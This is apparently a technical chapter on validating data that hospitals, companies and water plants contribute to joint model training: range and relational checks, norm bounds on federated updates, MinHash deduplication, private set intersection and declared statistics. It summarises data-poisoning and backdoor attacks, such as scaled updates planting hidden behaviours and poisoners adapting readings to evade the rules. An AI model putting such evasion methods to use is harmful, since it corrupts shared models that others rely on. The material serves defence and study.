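
If the values are in milligrams per decilitre, almost every row fails and the program rejects the table. If weights are in pounds, only patients heavier than 136 kilograms fail, and a 70-kilogram patient passes as weighing 154 kilograms. If only one ward makes this mistake, very few of B's rows will be out of range. If the values are in milligrams per litre, healthy patients fail, while a patient with severe kidney failure and a true value of 800 passes with a healthy-looking 90. If the program dropped the failing values and kept the rest, it would train on the worst-affected patients as if they were well. The share of values that fail therefore matters even when the program removes each one.

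For some records whose unit was unknown, the DISCOVER CKD researchers compared the distribution of values in the whole column with the distributions expected for different units and chose the closest logical match. This method can reveal an error that leaves every individual value plausible, but it requires an expected distribution.

### True values outside the range

Narrower bounds would catch more of the weights in pounds, but they would also reject real patients. An American research network, described in *The Patient Outcomes Research To Advance Learning (PORTAL) Network*, counted adult heights as plausible only from 4 feet to under 8 feet, and weights only from 50 to under 1,000 pounds. It excluded 6,954 of about 6.26 million people, or 0.11 percent, because they had no plausible weight, height or body mass index. But some adults with dwarfism are shorter than 4 feet, and the height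 rule removes their correct measurements, so the rate of false rejections can be high in a small group even when it is low overall.

*Foot Posture Outweighs Habitual Footwear in Discriminating Concurrent Lower-Limb Pain in Children* classes a body mass index below 11 or above 35 as biologically implausible. Twenty of the 4,408 children in the study had such values. The paper keeps them in the main analysis and repeats the analysis without them.

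The Antarctic ozone hole is the best-known case of a real event outside the expected range. NASA's software flagged satellite readings below 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone, as doubtful. According to RealClimate (2017), a blog by climate scientists, the number of flagged readings jumped in October 1983, and NASA's scientists noticed and investigated. In such cases, people usually suspect the sensor first. The only public real-time ground measurements in Antarctica came from the South Pole and showed about 300 units, which made the satellite look wrong, although its readings outside the polar vortex were normal. Bhartia (2018), a member of the NASA team, recounts that in May 1985 Joseph Farman and colleagues published the paper that brought the hole to wide attention.

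NASA's software kept the flagged readings, so its scientists could go back to them. In an enclave, a program that rejected any table with too many low readings would have thrown away the most important data in the file, and nobody outside the contributor could have found out why. The hospitals can reduce this danger by using two sets of bounds. The program would reject a table only for values outside wide bounds, which exclude the practically impossible, and each hospital would apply narrower bounds in its dry run, where staff can look up the patient.

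Wide bounds rarely reject real data. *Assessing the quality of electronic health record data* used limits of 2.5 and 25 percent for HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, and limits of 12 and 70 for body mass index. In the records of diabetes patients at the University of Florida, 99.98 percent of the HbA1c values and 99.91 percent of the body mass indexes were within these limits. But the limits would also accept an HbA1c of 5 mistyped as 15.

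### Rules that link two or more fields

The program can detect some errors only by comparing fields. An admission date of 9 March and a discharge date of 3 March are each valid alone, but a patient cannot be discharged before being admitted. The rule "discharged ≥ admitted" also detects swapped date columns, which the schema could not. It misses the swap only in stays that begin and end on the same day.

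Such rules find many errors in practice. *Timing errors and temporal uncertainty in clinical databases* cites an Australian drug and alcohol service where 834 of 9,379 admissions (8.9 percent) had a start time after their end time. The review also lists rules that compare a patient's age with the dates of birth and admission, or require every timestamp from a stay to fall between admission and discharge. In the Florida records, 98.68 percent of visit dates fell between the patient's birth and death. The other 1.32 percent is about 15 times the failure rate for body mass index, although a visit before birth is much less likely to be a rare true case.

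A rule can also fail because whoever wrote it misunderstood how hospitals record data. *Electronic health record data quality variability across a multistate clinical research network* reports that more than half of the records at every site with laboratory results failed rules on laboratory times, mostly because of the recorded time of specimen collection. Rules against future dates failed less than 0.01 percent of the time at most sites, though 2 percent of one site's death dates were in the future. When a rule fails at every site, the likely cause is a difference in what the timestamp means. The hospitals would have to discover this in dry runs, since a program that enforced the rule would reject every hospital's contribution.

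Arithmetic provides another kind of rule. If a table contains a total and its parts, the program can add up the parts and compare:

|*total* − (*part*₁ + … + *part*ₖ)| ≤ *tolerance*

The tolerance has to allow for rounding. When a hospital rounds three costs and their total to whole euros, each of the four numbers can be off by up to half a euro, so the reported total can differ from the sum of the reported costs by up to two euros. With a tolerance of zero, the program would reject many correct rows.

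Agreement between fields is weak evidence that they are correct when software calculated one from the others. In the study of children's feet, the researchers recomputed every body mass index from height and weight, and all matched the recorded values to within 0.006. A program had probably calculated the recorded values, in which case a mistyped height would have produced a wrong index that still matched. The study's other cross-field rule compared answers that people had given separately. It found 19 records that reported pain but named no site, or named a site but reported no pain. The researchers removed these records because they could not resolve the contradictions without the original forms.

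Rules like these do not protect a field that none of them mentions. In the hospitals' table, the program can check the dates against each other, but it cannot work out from the other columns whether a patient returned within thirty days, which is what the model learns to predict. A later row might record the second stay, but the table has no patient identifier to connect the two. The column the model learns to predict could therefore contain any mixture of zeros and ones without breaking a rule.

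### Physical laws as a condition of entry

Industrial data offer stronger relations between fields, because physical laws link the readings from pumps and tanks. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses such relations to decide which data may enter a joint training run. In its scenario, water plants train a shared intrusion detector. Each plant trains on its own sensor readings and sends only the resulting change in the model's weights, called an update. The detector learns to reproduce normal readings and raises an alarm when it reproduces new ones badly. A compromised plant can poison the detector by adding readings from an attack to its normal data, so that the detector learns to treat that attack as normal.

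The rules, which Nijsse and colleagues call invariants, come in two families. A coupling connects a pump or valve to a flow meter. When the pump runs steadily, the meter should show its usual flow, and when the pump stops, the meter should show none:

*r* = *measured flow* − (*usual flow* if the pump is on, 0 if it is off)

A tank balance expresses conservation of mass. The change in a tank's level should match the water flowing in and out:

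*r* = *change in level* − (*a*₁*F*₁ + *a*₂*F*₂ + … + *c*)

Each *F* is a metered flow, each *a* converts a flow into a change in level, and *c* accounts for leaks and sensor bias. In both cases *r* is the residual, the amount by which the readings deviate from the rule.

A program mines the rules from a recording made while nobody was attacking the plant. It looks for pumps and valves whose on and off states divide a flow's readings into two clearly separate groups, and it fits each tank's level changes to the flow meters by linear regression. In the stricter setting, it keeps the resulting balance rule only if the flows explain at least 60 percent of the variance in the level changes. It sets each rule's tolerance at 1.5 times the 99.9th percentile of the residuals in a separate part of the clean recording. A row fails if it breaks any rule that applies to it, and the gate admits a batch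 if at most 1 percent of its rows fail.

Nijsse and colleagues tested this on two physical testbeds and a simulation. SWaT is a small water treatment plant with 51 sensors and actuators, WADI is a distribution network with 127 channels, and BATADAL simulates a city's water supply. They divided the clean recordings into 25 shards to stand in for honest plants. The gate rejected none of them, and the highest share of failing rows in any shard was 0.51 percent. This evidence is good but limited. Zero rejections in 25 would be compatible with a true rejection rate of up to about 11 percent even if the shards were independent, but they are consecutive pieces of three recordings. The rules applied to each shard also came from the same plant as the shard, so the experiment doesn't show how rules from one plant would perform on honest data from another.

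The researchers then fabricated data in ways that break the relations between channels. One method shifts the pump and valve states by five minutes relative to the sensors, so that pumps appear to run without moving water. Every channel keeps the same values, so no range check or histogram of a single channel could detect the change. Another method multiplies all flows by 1.3 and leaves the tank levels unchanged. The gate rejected all of these fabrications on SWaT and BATADAL. On WADI it admitted 3 percent of the batches with shifted states and 23.5 percent of those with scaled flows, because consumers' water use there is unmetered and the program found no reliable tank balance.

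Recorded attacks were harder to detect than fabrications. In one of SWaT's 35 attacks, attackers switched off a pump but a standby pump kept the water moving, which broke a coupling. In another, they lowered a tank's level reading by a millimetre per second while the meters showed the tank filling. An attack counted as detected if more than 1 percent of its rows broke a rule. Five rules detected 12 of the 35, and nine rules detected 20. The researchers got the nine rules by loosening the mining thresholds after seeing the five miss a ten-hour attack, so the higher figure is partly fitted to the attacks it counts. On WADI, seven rules detected 3 of 14 attacks.

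To test the effect on training, three of ten plants replayed recorded attacks as normal data. These poisoners knew all nine rules and adjusted their sensor readings to satisfy them. Recall was the share of readings during the targeted attacks that the detector flagged. Across five ways of combining the plants' updates, the gate removed 78 percent of the recall loss from unfiltered replay (95 percent confidence interval, 57 to 97 percent). With plain averaging, recall over all 20 runs was 19.8 percent with honest plants alone, 13.3 percent under unfiltered replay and 18.6 percent with the gate. The detector missed most of the targeted readings even without poisoning, so the gate restored a modest ability to detect them.

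When the poisoners adjusted their readings to obey the relational rules, they distorted their own attack patterns, and this alone removed 55 percent of the damage. The gate still admitted 38 of 60 adjusted batches and excluded on average only 1.1 of the three poisoners. In one adjusted batch, a flow meter reads −62 cubic metres per hour, which a range check with a lower bound of zero would have rejected. Range checks and relational rules are therefore worth running together, because a poisoner who repairs one kind of violation may create another.

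The hospitals have no comparably strong rules. Creatinine tends to rise with age, but many old patients have healthy kidneys and some young patients have unhealthy ones, so a rule tight enough to expose shuffled rows would reject real patients. Nijsse and colleagues saw a similar limit on a fourth testbed, built mainly around a boiler and a steam turbine. The program found no couplings there and only three weak balances, and the gate admitted every batch.

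In their design, which does not use an enclave, each plant commits to a batch of 1,024 rows and proves in zero knowledge, in about twelve seconds, that at most one of 32 randomly chosen rows breaks a rule. Sampling works when many rows are bad, but it can't support the limit on averages derived above, because the sample would miss a single extreme row 97 percent of the time. The proof also doesn't tie the update to the batch, so a plant could commit to honest data and train on something else. An enclave solves both problems if its program checks every row and trains on the table it checked.

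### Genuine records in the wrong place

Nijsse and colleagues also cut honest recordings into twelve segments and rearranged the segments. Only 0.12 to 0.36 percent of the rows then broke a rule, well under the 1 percent limit. Each rule uses the values in one row, or in that row and the one before it. The readings satisfied the rules when the sensors recorded them, and moving them doesn't change their values, so violations can occur only where two segments meet.

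Some replayed attacks pass for the same reason. If an intruder really opens a valve and the meters record the flow, the readings obey conservation of mass even though the plant is under attack. The claim that they show normal operation is false, but no sensor measures that. Hospital C could likewise pass off ten-year-old records as recent by moving both dates forward by the same amount, or leave out every patient who died. Each remaining row would still describe a real stay in which discharge followed admission. Detecting such misuse requires evidence of where and when the records arose, such as signatures from the measuring devices, and of why the contributor selected them.

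### Bounds on hidden model updates

Many systems for private training describe their checks as "input validation" but test model updates rather than data. In federated learning, each participant trains locally and sends the server an update, which is a long list of numbers. The updates stay encrypted until the server has added them together. The server can require a proof that each update *u* satisfies ‖*u*‖ ≤ *B*, where the norm ‖*u*‖ measures the update's size. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the L∞ norm is the largest entry, ignoring signs.

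The guarantee resembles the one for ages. If the server averages *m* updates and one participant replaces an honest update with another within the size limit *B*, the average moves by at most 2*B*/*m*. In image experiments in *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021), one participant among 30 or 40 could plant a hidden behaviour in the model in a single round by multiplying its update by 30 or 100. A suitable L2 bound stopped this attack.

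The bound worked less well against an attacker who participated in every round and targeted rare inputs. One such attacker taught the model to read European-style sevens as ones, and another taught it to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. The first succeeded half of the time after 75 rounds, and the second after 500. Lycklama and colleagues point out that these attackers need only train on bad data and can otherwise follow the protocol honestly.

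*ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) proves similar bounds with much less communication. The paper warns against checking only a random sample of an update's entries, because one or a few very large entries can corrupt a model. Its proofs cover every entry but limit only the update's size. An update that improves the model has the same norm as its exact opposite, which makes the model worse.

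Nijsse and colleagues compared the two kinds of check. Norm clipping, which shrinks any update above the bound, admitted every update from the plants that trained on poisoned readings, and recall fell by 2.7 to 6.5 percentage points. Their data gate rejected all of those batches before the poisoners adapted to its rules. However, it admitted every plant that trained on honest readings and then tampered with its update. In the hospitals' arrangement, the enclave computes the updates, so no hospital can tamper with one. A hospital can still submit false rows, which may produce updates of ordinary size.

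## Duplicates and near-duplicates

If hospital C copies a valid row, a check that tests one row at a time will accept the copy, because its age is within the bounds, its discharge follows its admission and its diagnosis is on the agreed list. The program has to compare rows with one another to find copies.

### Exact copies

Two records are exact duplicates if they are identical after normalisation, which removes differences that carry no meaning. For text, the program might convert everything to lowercase and reduce each run of spaces to one. For the hospitals' table, it would write 70 and 70.0 the same way. The program then hashes each record and checks whether it has already seen that hash. Each record needs only one hash and one lookup, so even hospital A's 60,000 rows take very little time.

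Comparing hashes misses a copied record if a single character differs, because cryptographic hash functions are designed to produce an unrelated output after any change to the input. The widely used SHA-256, for example, turns "hello" into a value that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Two hashes show whether the records are identical, but not how similar they are. If hospital C adds 0.1 kilograms to the weight in every copied row, none of the hashes match.

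To catch near-duplicates, the program needs a measure of similarity and a threshold. A record is a near-duplicate if its similarity to another record reaches the threshold.

### MinHash

For text, the usual measure starts from shingles, which are overlapping runs of *w* consecutive words. With *w* = 3, the sentence "please restart the router and try again" has five shingles, from "please restart the" to "and try again". Replacing "router" with "modem" changes three of them. The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of shingles they share, divided by the number that occur in either:

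*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The two sentences share two shingles and have eight between them, so *J* = 0.25.

Changing one word lowers the similarity score much more in a short text than in a long one. With five-word shingles, changing a word in the middle of a 100-word message gives a similarity of 0.90 to the original, while the same change in a 20-word message gives 0.52. At the common threshold of 0.8, the program would flag the long copy and miss the short one.

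Comparing every pair of texts becomes too slow as the number of texts grows. Leskovec, Rajaraman and Ullman, in *Mining of Massive Datasets*, calculate that a million documents form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, which would take nearly six days to compare at a million comparisons per second. Ten million documents would take more than a year. MinHash avoids most of this work by compressing each document into a short signature and comparing only documents whose signatures partly agree.

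To make a signature, the program hashes every shingle in a document and keeps the smallest result. The chance that two documents have the same smallest value equals their Jaccard similarity, because a random hash function is equally likely to give the smallest value to any of the shingles in the two documents. The minimums match exactly when both documents contain that shingle. In the example, the documents share two of the eight shingles, so the minimums match with probability 2/8. *Syntactic Clustering of the Web*, a 1997 paper by Andrei Broder and colleagues, states the underlying theorem.

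The program repeats this with, say, 100 different hash functions. The share of positions at which two signatures agree estimates *J* with a standard error of at most 0.05. At four bytes per number, a signature takes 400 bytes however long the document is. This fits the "few hundred bytes" that Broder gives for a very large collection in *Identifying and Filtering Near-Duplicate Documents*.

The next step, banding, picks out the pairs worth comparing. The program divides each signature into *b* bands of *r* numbers and puts two documents in the same bucket if all the numbers in some band agree. For two documents with similarity *s*, a given band agrees with probability *s*ʳ and disagrees with probability 1 − *s*ʳ. All *b* bands disagree with probability (1 − *s*ʳ)ᵇ, so the chance that the documents share at least one bucket is

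*P* = 1 − (1 − *s*ʳ)ᵇ

With 20 bands of five numbers, this gives:

| Similarity *s* | Chance of sharing a bucket |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 47% |
| 0.6 | 80% |
| 0.7 | 97.5% |
| 0.8 | 99.96% |

At *s* = 0.8, for instance, a band agrees with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.328, and all 20 disagree with probability 0.672²⁰, or about 0.0004.

The program then computes the true similarity of each pair that shares a bucket, so a dissimilar pair in the same bucket takes a little time to check but causes no error. The program misses any similar pair that never shares a bucket, a drawback Leskovec (2025) points out in *Mining Massive Datasets*. The enclave should draw the hash functions at random during the run, because a contributor who knew them could keep altering a copy until it shared no bucket with the original.

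### Paraphrases, images and table rows

MinHash cannot recognise a paraphrase, because "turn your modem off, then on" has no shingle in common with the instruction to restart the router. An embedding can help here. It is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for an item, such that items with similar content get similar lists. The program compares two embeddings *u* and *v* by the cosine of the angle between them:

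cos(*u*, *v*) = *u* · *v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

*Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) reports that earlier research found that removing texts with similar meanings reduces memorisation more than exact matching does. But running a neural network on every record takes far more computation than hashing, and the contributors have to approve the network along with the rest of the program. The similarity threshold is also hard to choose. "We have approved your refund" and "we have refused your refund" may have very similar embeddings, and a support model needs to learn the difference.

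For images, embeddings help detect even crude copies. Cropping or resizing a picture changes most of its bytes, and a picture has no words to turn into shingles. A network that is insensitive to such changes will give the copy and the original nearly the same embedding. But if it was trained mainly on everyday photographs, it may also give nearly the same embedding to two healthy people's chest X-rays.

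Rows in a table are short and their fields have known meanings, so a separate rule for each field works better than either method. The hospitals might call two stays near-duplicates if sex, diagnosis and both dates are equal, the ages differ by at most one year, the weights by at most 2 kilograms and the creatinine values by at most 5 percent. Because the dates must be equal, the program only needs to compare rows with the same admission date, which reduces the 1.8 billion pairs in hospital A's table to about 1.6 million if the table covers three years. Sometimes one field is enough. *Randomized Masked Finetuning*, for example, includes a filter that removes records containing duplicate email addresses.

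### Memorisation, weight and payment

Language models reproduce repeated training text more readily than text they have seen once. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), models trained on deduplicated web text memorised ten times less than a model trained on the original. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) re-examined those models and found that deduplication reduced memorisation of passages repeated up to about 100 times in the original text, but not of passages repeated more often. Deduplication may have missed slightly different copies of the most common passages.

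Duplicates also matter in fine-tuning, which is what the three companies with support conversations would be doing. The model may memorise repeated passages, and these could include a customer's address. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) tried to predict which passages a model would memorise. For two of its models, on chat logs and on company emails, text features and the number of duplicates predicted this better than the model's loss and gradients. The paper concludes that duplication accounts for most memorisation.

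In *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025), an image generator trained on small photographs similarly memorised the duplicated ones and generalised from the rest.

Copies also give their contributor more influence. If hospital C adds five slightly altered copies of each of its 10,000 rows, its share of the pooled data rises from 10 to 40 percent (60,000 of 150,000 rows). Range checks still limit how far invented ages could move the pooled mean, but the limit rises from 12 years to 48. Federated learning has the same weakness, because the standard method weights each participant's update by its number of records.

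If the hospitals share revenue by row count, C's copies also multiply its claim by six. *TuneAhead* (2026), which predicts how well fine-tuning will work, notes that duplicates inflate a dataset's size while lowering its information density. It measures duplication as the share of record pairs whose similarity reaches a threshold. That measure would be a poor basis for judging C, because the 60,000 rows form 10,000 groups of six, each group contains 15 pairs, and the resulting 150,000 pairs are only 0.008 percent of all pairs in the table. The hospitals should instead count the surplus rows, meaning all but one row in each group, which make up 83 percent of C's table.

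### Loose copies that escape the filter

A threshold of 0.8 leaves in place many copies that a model still learns from. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much such copies contribute by inserting artificial 100-token passages, along with altered copies of each, into the training data of four small language models. They then tested how reliably someone could tell from a model's output whether it had trained on the original passage, and calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect as the altered ones.

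The table shows what one altered copy was worth for GPT-Neo, one of the four models, when the replacement tokens were plausible in context. The middle column gives the copy's approximate similarity to the original, measured with five-token shingles and assuming the replaced tokens are at random positions.

| Tokens replaced, of 100 | Jaccard similarity | Worth in exact copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
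| 15 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.19 |

A filter set at 0.8 would keep all of these copies. Two copies with ten replaced tokens each would add more to memorisation than one exact copy, which the filter would remove. Paraphrases written by other language models added only 0.13 to 0.34 times as much as an exact copy, and added more when they shared more word sequences with the original. Embeddings are therefore more useful for finding padded data than for preventing memorisation. A lower MinHash threshold would probably prevent more memorisation.

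Shilov and colleagues also searched SlimPajama, a public training set whose makers had cut almost half of the original data by removing documents with a similarity above 0.8, measured on 13-token shingles. The researchers estimated that passages still occurring 1,000 times each had, on average, another 4,000 versions within 14 edits. A stricter filter that deletes any repeated run of 50 tokens would still leave about 2,500 versions within 20 edits. The researchers chose passages that were already common, and they scanned 5 percent of the data and extrapolated, so the figures show that near-duplicates can be numerous but not how many a typical passage has.

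Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, removed near-duplicates at a similarity threshold of 0.8 from a set of news articles, which many outlets publish in slightly different versions, and retrained the model. They then applied a test that judges from a model's behaviour whether a given article was in its training data, set to be wrong about 5 percent of absent articles. The test still wrongly reported 92 percent of absent articles as present when the remaining versions had similarities from 0.5 to 0.7, and 99 percent when the similarities were from 0.7 to 0.8. In a separate run where the model had seen only paraphrases with different wording, the error rate was 10 percent.

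This affects disputes as well as privacy. If one of the support companies tests the finished model for a conversation it never contributed, the result may be positive because a partner supplied a similar one. Lowering the threshold would remove more of these loose copies, but also more genuine records that happen to resemble each other.

### Copies held by different contributors

During the dry run, each hospital can find copies within its own table but not copies in another hospital's table. An enclave that holds all the decrypted tables can find both kinds by indexing all the rows together, and it can search for near-duplicates as easily as for exact ones. If the program reported to hospital B that forty of its rows also appear in hospital A's table, B would learn that those patients had been treated at A. The program should therefore remove or down-weight the extra copies without reporting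 them to anyone.

Contributors who keep their data on their own systems can use private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two parties find the records they both hold without revealing the others. Exchanging plain hashes isn't safe, because the contents of a row are often guessable. Someone at A who knows a neighbour's age, sex and admission date could hash every plausible combination of the other fields and look for a match in B's list.

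*Privacy-Preserving Data Deduplication for Enhancing Federated Learning of Language Models (Extended Version)* (Abadi, Dasu and Sarkar, 2024) extends this technique to many participants with a protocol called EP-MPD. It arranges the participants as a binary tree, so 256 participants need 255 runs of a group protocol, whereas running a separate protocol for every pair would take 32,640 runs. A single search for records that all participants hold would miss those held by only two. With four hospitals, A and B would first compare their records while C and D did the same, and the first hospital in each pair would delete what it shared with the second. A and B would then compare their remaining records with those of C and D and delete the matches, leaving each record at exactly one hospital.

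In the faster of its two versions, participants encrypt their records under pairwise shared keys and send them to an enclave, which reports the encrypted values that occur more than once. The records stay hidden from the enclave, but the number that each pair of participants has in common is revealed to it. With 50 participants, 524,288 records each and 30 percent duplication, this took 1,160 seconds. The slower version, which also hides the size of the overlaps from the enclave, took 7,653 seconds.

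Abadi and colleagues then fine-tuned two versions of GPT-2, an early language model, across ten simulated participants, after adding 10 to 30 percent duplicates to seven sets of texts. Deduplication improved perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by up to 19.62 percent and reduced running time by up to 27.95 percent. The largest perplexity gain came from a small set of Shakespeare's plays. On a larger set of haiku, the same model's perplexity improved by 1 to 4 percent. Running time typically fell by about 8, 16 and 22 percent at the three levels of duplication, roughly as expected when training on fewer records.

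Ye, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *FedRW*, reduce the weight of repeated records instead of deleting them. Pairs of participants run private set intersection directly with each other, without an enclave, and exchange how often each shared record occurs. A record that occurs *C* times in all then has this weight in training, where *ε* is a tiny constant:

*w* = 1 / (ln(*C* + 1) + *ε*)

Under this formula, a unique record has a weight of about 1.44. If five participants hold the same record, each copy has a weight of 0.56, so together they count about 1.9 times as much as a unique record, rather than five times. Repetition still increases a record's influence, but much more slowly than the number of copies grows.

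With a larger version of GPT-2, again on haiku with 30 percent duplication, FedRW's perplexity was up to 11.42 percent better than EP-MPD's. Its preprocessing was up to 28.78 times faster, but Ye and colleagues took EP-MPD's times from the earlier paper, so some of that difference may come from hardware. Deletion sometimes did harm. With a smaller model, deduplicating the plays raised perplexity from 15.07 to 16.09, while reweighting lowered it to 14.50. Deletion had reduced that dataset from 542 texts to 417, which may have left the model too little to learn from.

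Both protocols have to finish before training starts, and a participant who drops out can force everyone to begin again. *Deduplication-while-Training* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) runs deduplication and training at the same time. A key server helps each participant turn every record *m* into a protected tag, without learning anything about the record. The participant hashes the record, raises the hash to a random power *r* and sends the result to the server, which raises it to its own secret power *k*. The participant then removes *r*, which leaves the tag *H*(*m*)ᵏ.

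A second server keeps a table of tags. The first participant to claim a tag puts the matching record in a "hot" queue and trains on it, while others who hold the record keep their copies in a "cold" queue. If the first participant disconnects, another moves its copy to the hot queue. In tests with ten participants and a very small language model, this cut recovery time after dropouts by up to 93.04 percent compared with EP-MPD, and deduplication time when new participants joined by up to 94.18 percent. The server weights each participant's update by the number of records it trained on, not the number it holds, so contributing copies of other participants' records adds no weight. But credit for a shared record goes to whoever claimed it first.

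All three protocols match only identical records, though Wang and colleagues say that fuzzy matching could replace this step in theirs. All three are also designed for participants who follow the rules. If a hospital added 0.1 kilograms to each weight, its copies would pass as new records. A hospital could also submit guessed rows and learn from the matches whether a particular person had been a patient elsewhere. For the three hospitals, a single enclave that searches for near-duplicates without reporting the matches is safer, provided they trust the hardware.

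### Repeated rows as a sign of fabrication

Copying and altering real rows is an easy way to invent data, so duplicates can be a sign of fabrication as well as carelessness. Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, examined 526 clinical trials submitted to that journal between February 2017 and March 2020. Carlisle found false data in 67 (44 percent) of the 153 trials for which a spreadsheet with a row for each patient was available, and in 6 (2 percent) of the 373 for which there was only the paper with its summary tables.

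The two groups were not directly comparable, because at first the journal requested spreadsheets only for trials that looked suspicious. In 2019 it began to request them routinely from the countries that submitted the most papers, and about 43 percent of the spreadsheets it received after that still contained false data. "False data" included impossible values and wrong calculations as well as copied rows. One person made all the judgements. The gap between the groups is still too large for these weaknesses to explain easily. Summary figures gave little warning, since the patients' average characteristics at the start looked unremarkable by Carlisle's statistical test in 84 percent of the trials with false data.

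Copying was easy to miss even with the spreadsheets. One trial's spreadsheet had 536 rows and 91 columns. The journal had already published the trial when Carlisle sorted the rows by age, height and weight and saw that whole segments were copies. In another trial, Carlisle noticed only at the fourth revision that sequences of numbers repeated within the columns for one group of patients. The authors said that an uncredited medical student had made up the data.

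A program can search for such sequences without luck or patience. Suppose two randomly chosen patients have the same weight, to the nearest kilogram, with probability *p* = 0.02. In a table of *n* rows in random order, the expected number of places where a run of *L* weights repeats by chance is about

*n*² *p*ᴸ / 2

For hospital C's original 10,000 rows, this gives 0.16 for runs of five and about one in a million for runs of eight. A repeated run of eight weights would therefore be strong evidence of copying, unless C had sorted its table by weight or left many weights blank. C could defeat this test by shuffling the rows, but that would not hide the copies from a near-duplicate rule.

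Three trials by the same authors shared some participants, with details such as age, height or weight changed. Carlisle noticed this only after opening the spreadsheets together. In joint training, the equivalent would be two contributors submitting altered versions of the same invented patients, which only a search for near-duplicates across all the tables could find. Rows generated afresh, whether for gain or to poison the model, can all be distinct, in which case this search would miss them.

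### Genuine records that look like copies

A strict rule against near-duplicates would seriously damage the hospitals' model. Suppose a 71-year-old with heart failure goes home on 3 March and is readmitted on 20 March. The two rows have the same age, sex and diagnosis, and nearly the same weight and creatinine. Only the dates and perhaps the last column differ much, so a rule that ignored dates would delete one of the stays.

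The effect on the data depends on which row the program keeps. If 150 of 1,000 patients return once within thirty days, there are 1,150 stays, and 13 percent of them are marked as followed by a return. Keeping only each patient's first stay raises that share to 15 percent, while keeping only the last lowers it to zero and leaves the model no returns to learn from. Requiring both dates to match prevents this, but it also lets hospital C disguise its copies as return visits by changing the dates. A patient number that was meaningless outside the hospital would help the program recognise genuine repeat visits, although C could invent those numbers too.

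Identical rows can describe different people. Two healthy girls born in the same hospital on the same day may be discharged on the same day with the same diagnosis code, and with weight and creatinine left blank, so all eight fields match. The hospitals should therefore tolerate a small share of surplus rows. They can set that share after comparing the counts from their dry runs.

Standard phrases cause the same problem in text. Suppose two 100-word support replies share an identical 90-word block of greetings and instructions. With five-word shingles their similarity is 0.81, so a filter set at 0.8 deletes one, even if one reply approves a refund and the other refuses it. Shilov and colleagues found a similar pattern in Wikipedia's articles on French communes, which follow one template and differ only in the name and a few facts. The companies could remove agreed standard passages before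 computing shingles and still train on the full text.

A patient who moves from hospital A to hospital B has two genuine stays with different dates, and the model should learn from both. Both hospitals may occasionally record the same stay, for example when B runs a ward inside A's building. Deleting one of those rows is reasonable, but the choice of row affects which hospital gets credit. EP-MPD would take the row from whichever hospital came first in its list, and Wang and colleagues' system would credit the hospital that claimed it first. If payment depends on rows, giving each hospital half the weight and half the credit would be fairer.

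## Statistics declared in advance

The hospitals' rules on format, ranges and duplicates are the same for every table. A declaration is specific to one table. Before anyone opens the sealed data, the contributor states how many rows its table has, what a column averages, how many patients returned and so on. The program later recomputes these figures in the enclave and compares them. Hospital B's declaration might look like this:

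| Statistic | Declared value |
|---|---|
| Rows | 30,000 |
| Rows without a weight | 2,112 |
| Rows without creatinine | 903 |
| Lowest and highest age | 0 and 104 |
| Sum of all ages | 1,947,300 (a mean of 64.91) |
| Patients aged 0–17, 18–64, 65 and over | 1,204, 10,377 and 18,419 |
| Patients who returned within thirty days | 4,050 (13.5%) |
| SHA-256 hash of the file | 64 hexadecimal digits |

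The program can compute all of this while it reads the file for the schema and range checks, so the comparison adds very little work.

### From the hospital's own count to the enclave's

Hospital B exports its table, computes the statistics on its own machine and signs the declaration with a private key, so that B cannot later deny having made it. It then sends hospitals A and C a commitment, a hash of the table, the declaration and a salt. The salt is a long random number that B keeps secret from its partners so that they can't test guesses about its rows against the hash. Finally, B encrypts the table, the declaration and the salt and uploads them. Once the enclave has the decryption key, the program checks the signature and recomputes the commitment and every declared statistic. It accepts the table only if the signature is valid and all the recomputed values match.

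B has to commit to its declared statistics before the program runs. Otherwise, B could wait for a rejection and then quietly change the declaration to fit the file it had uploaded.

If the file's hash matches, every statistic that B computed correctly from that file must match too. The other figures are still useful, because a wrong hash shows only that something changed. If the program reports, only to hospital A, that it counted 41,250 rows instead of 60,000, A knows to look for a truncated file. Counts also stay the same when only the file format changes. If B saves the same table as a Parquet file, the hash changes but the number of returning patients doesn't.

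### Exact matches and tolerances

Counts, minima, maxima and hashes should match exactly. Means are harder to match because computers round decimal numbers after each addition, so the result can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. An enclave that divides a column among eight processors may therefore get a slightly different sum from the hospital's. The hospitals can avoid the problem by declaring sums of whole numbers, such as the total weight in tenths of a kilogram.

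If B declares a rounded mean, the program has to allow for the rounding. For a figure with *d* decimal places, the rule is

|*recomputed* − *declared*| ≤ 0.5 × 10⁻ᵈ

Suppose B declares a mean age of 64.9. Any true mean from 64.85 to 64.95 passes, so the sum of the ages can be anywhere from 1,945,500 to 1,948,500. Someone could lower the recorded ages of 30 patients by 60 years each, which reduces the sum by 1,800, and the mean could still match.

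Privacy can require a much larger tolerance. An exact declaration reveals that somebody aged 104 stayed at hospital B, and small counts can identify people in the same way. If B wants to show the declaration to its partners, it can add random noise to each count. Du, Tankala and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties*, recall the usual recipe, which draws the noise from a Laplace distribution with scale Δ/ε. Here Δ is the most that adding or removing one record can change the statistic, and ε sets the strength of the privacy, with smaller values giving more. One patient changes a count by at most 1, so with ε = 0.1 the scale is 10. The noise exceeds *t* in either direction with probability

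*P* = e^(−*t*/10)

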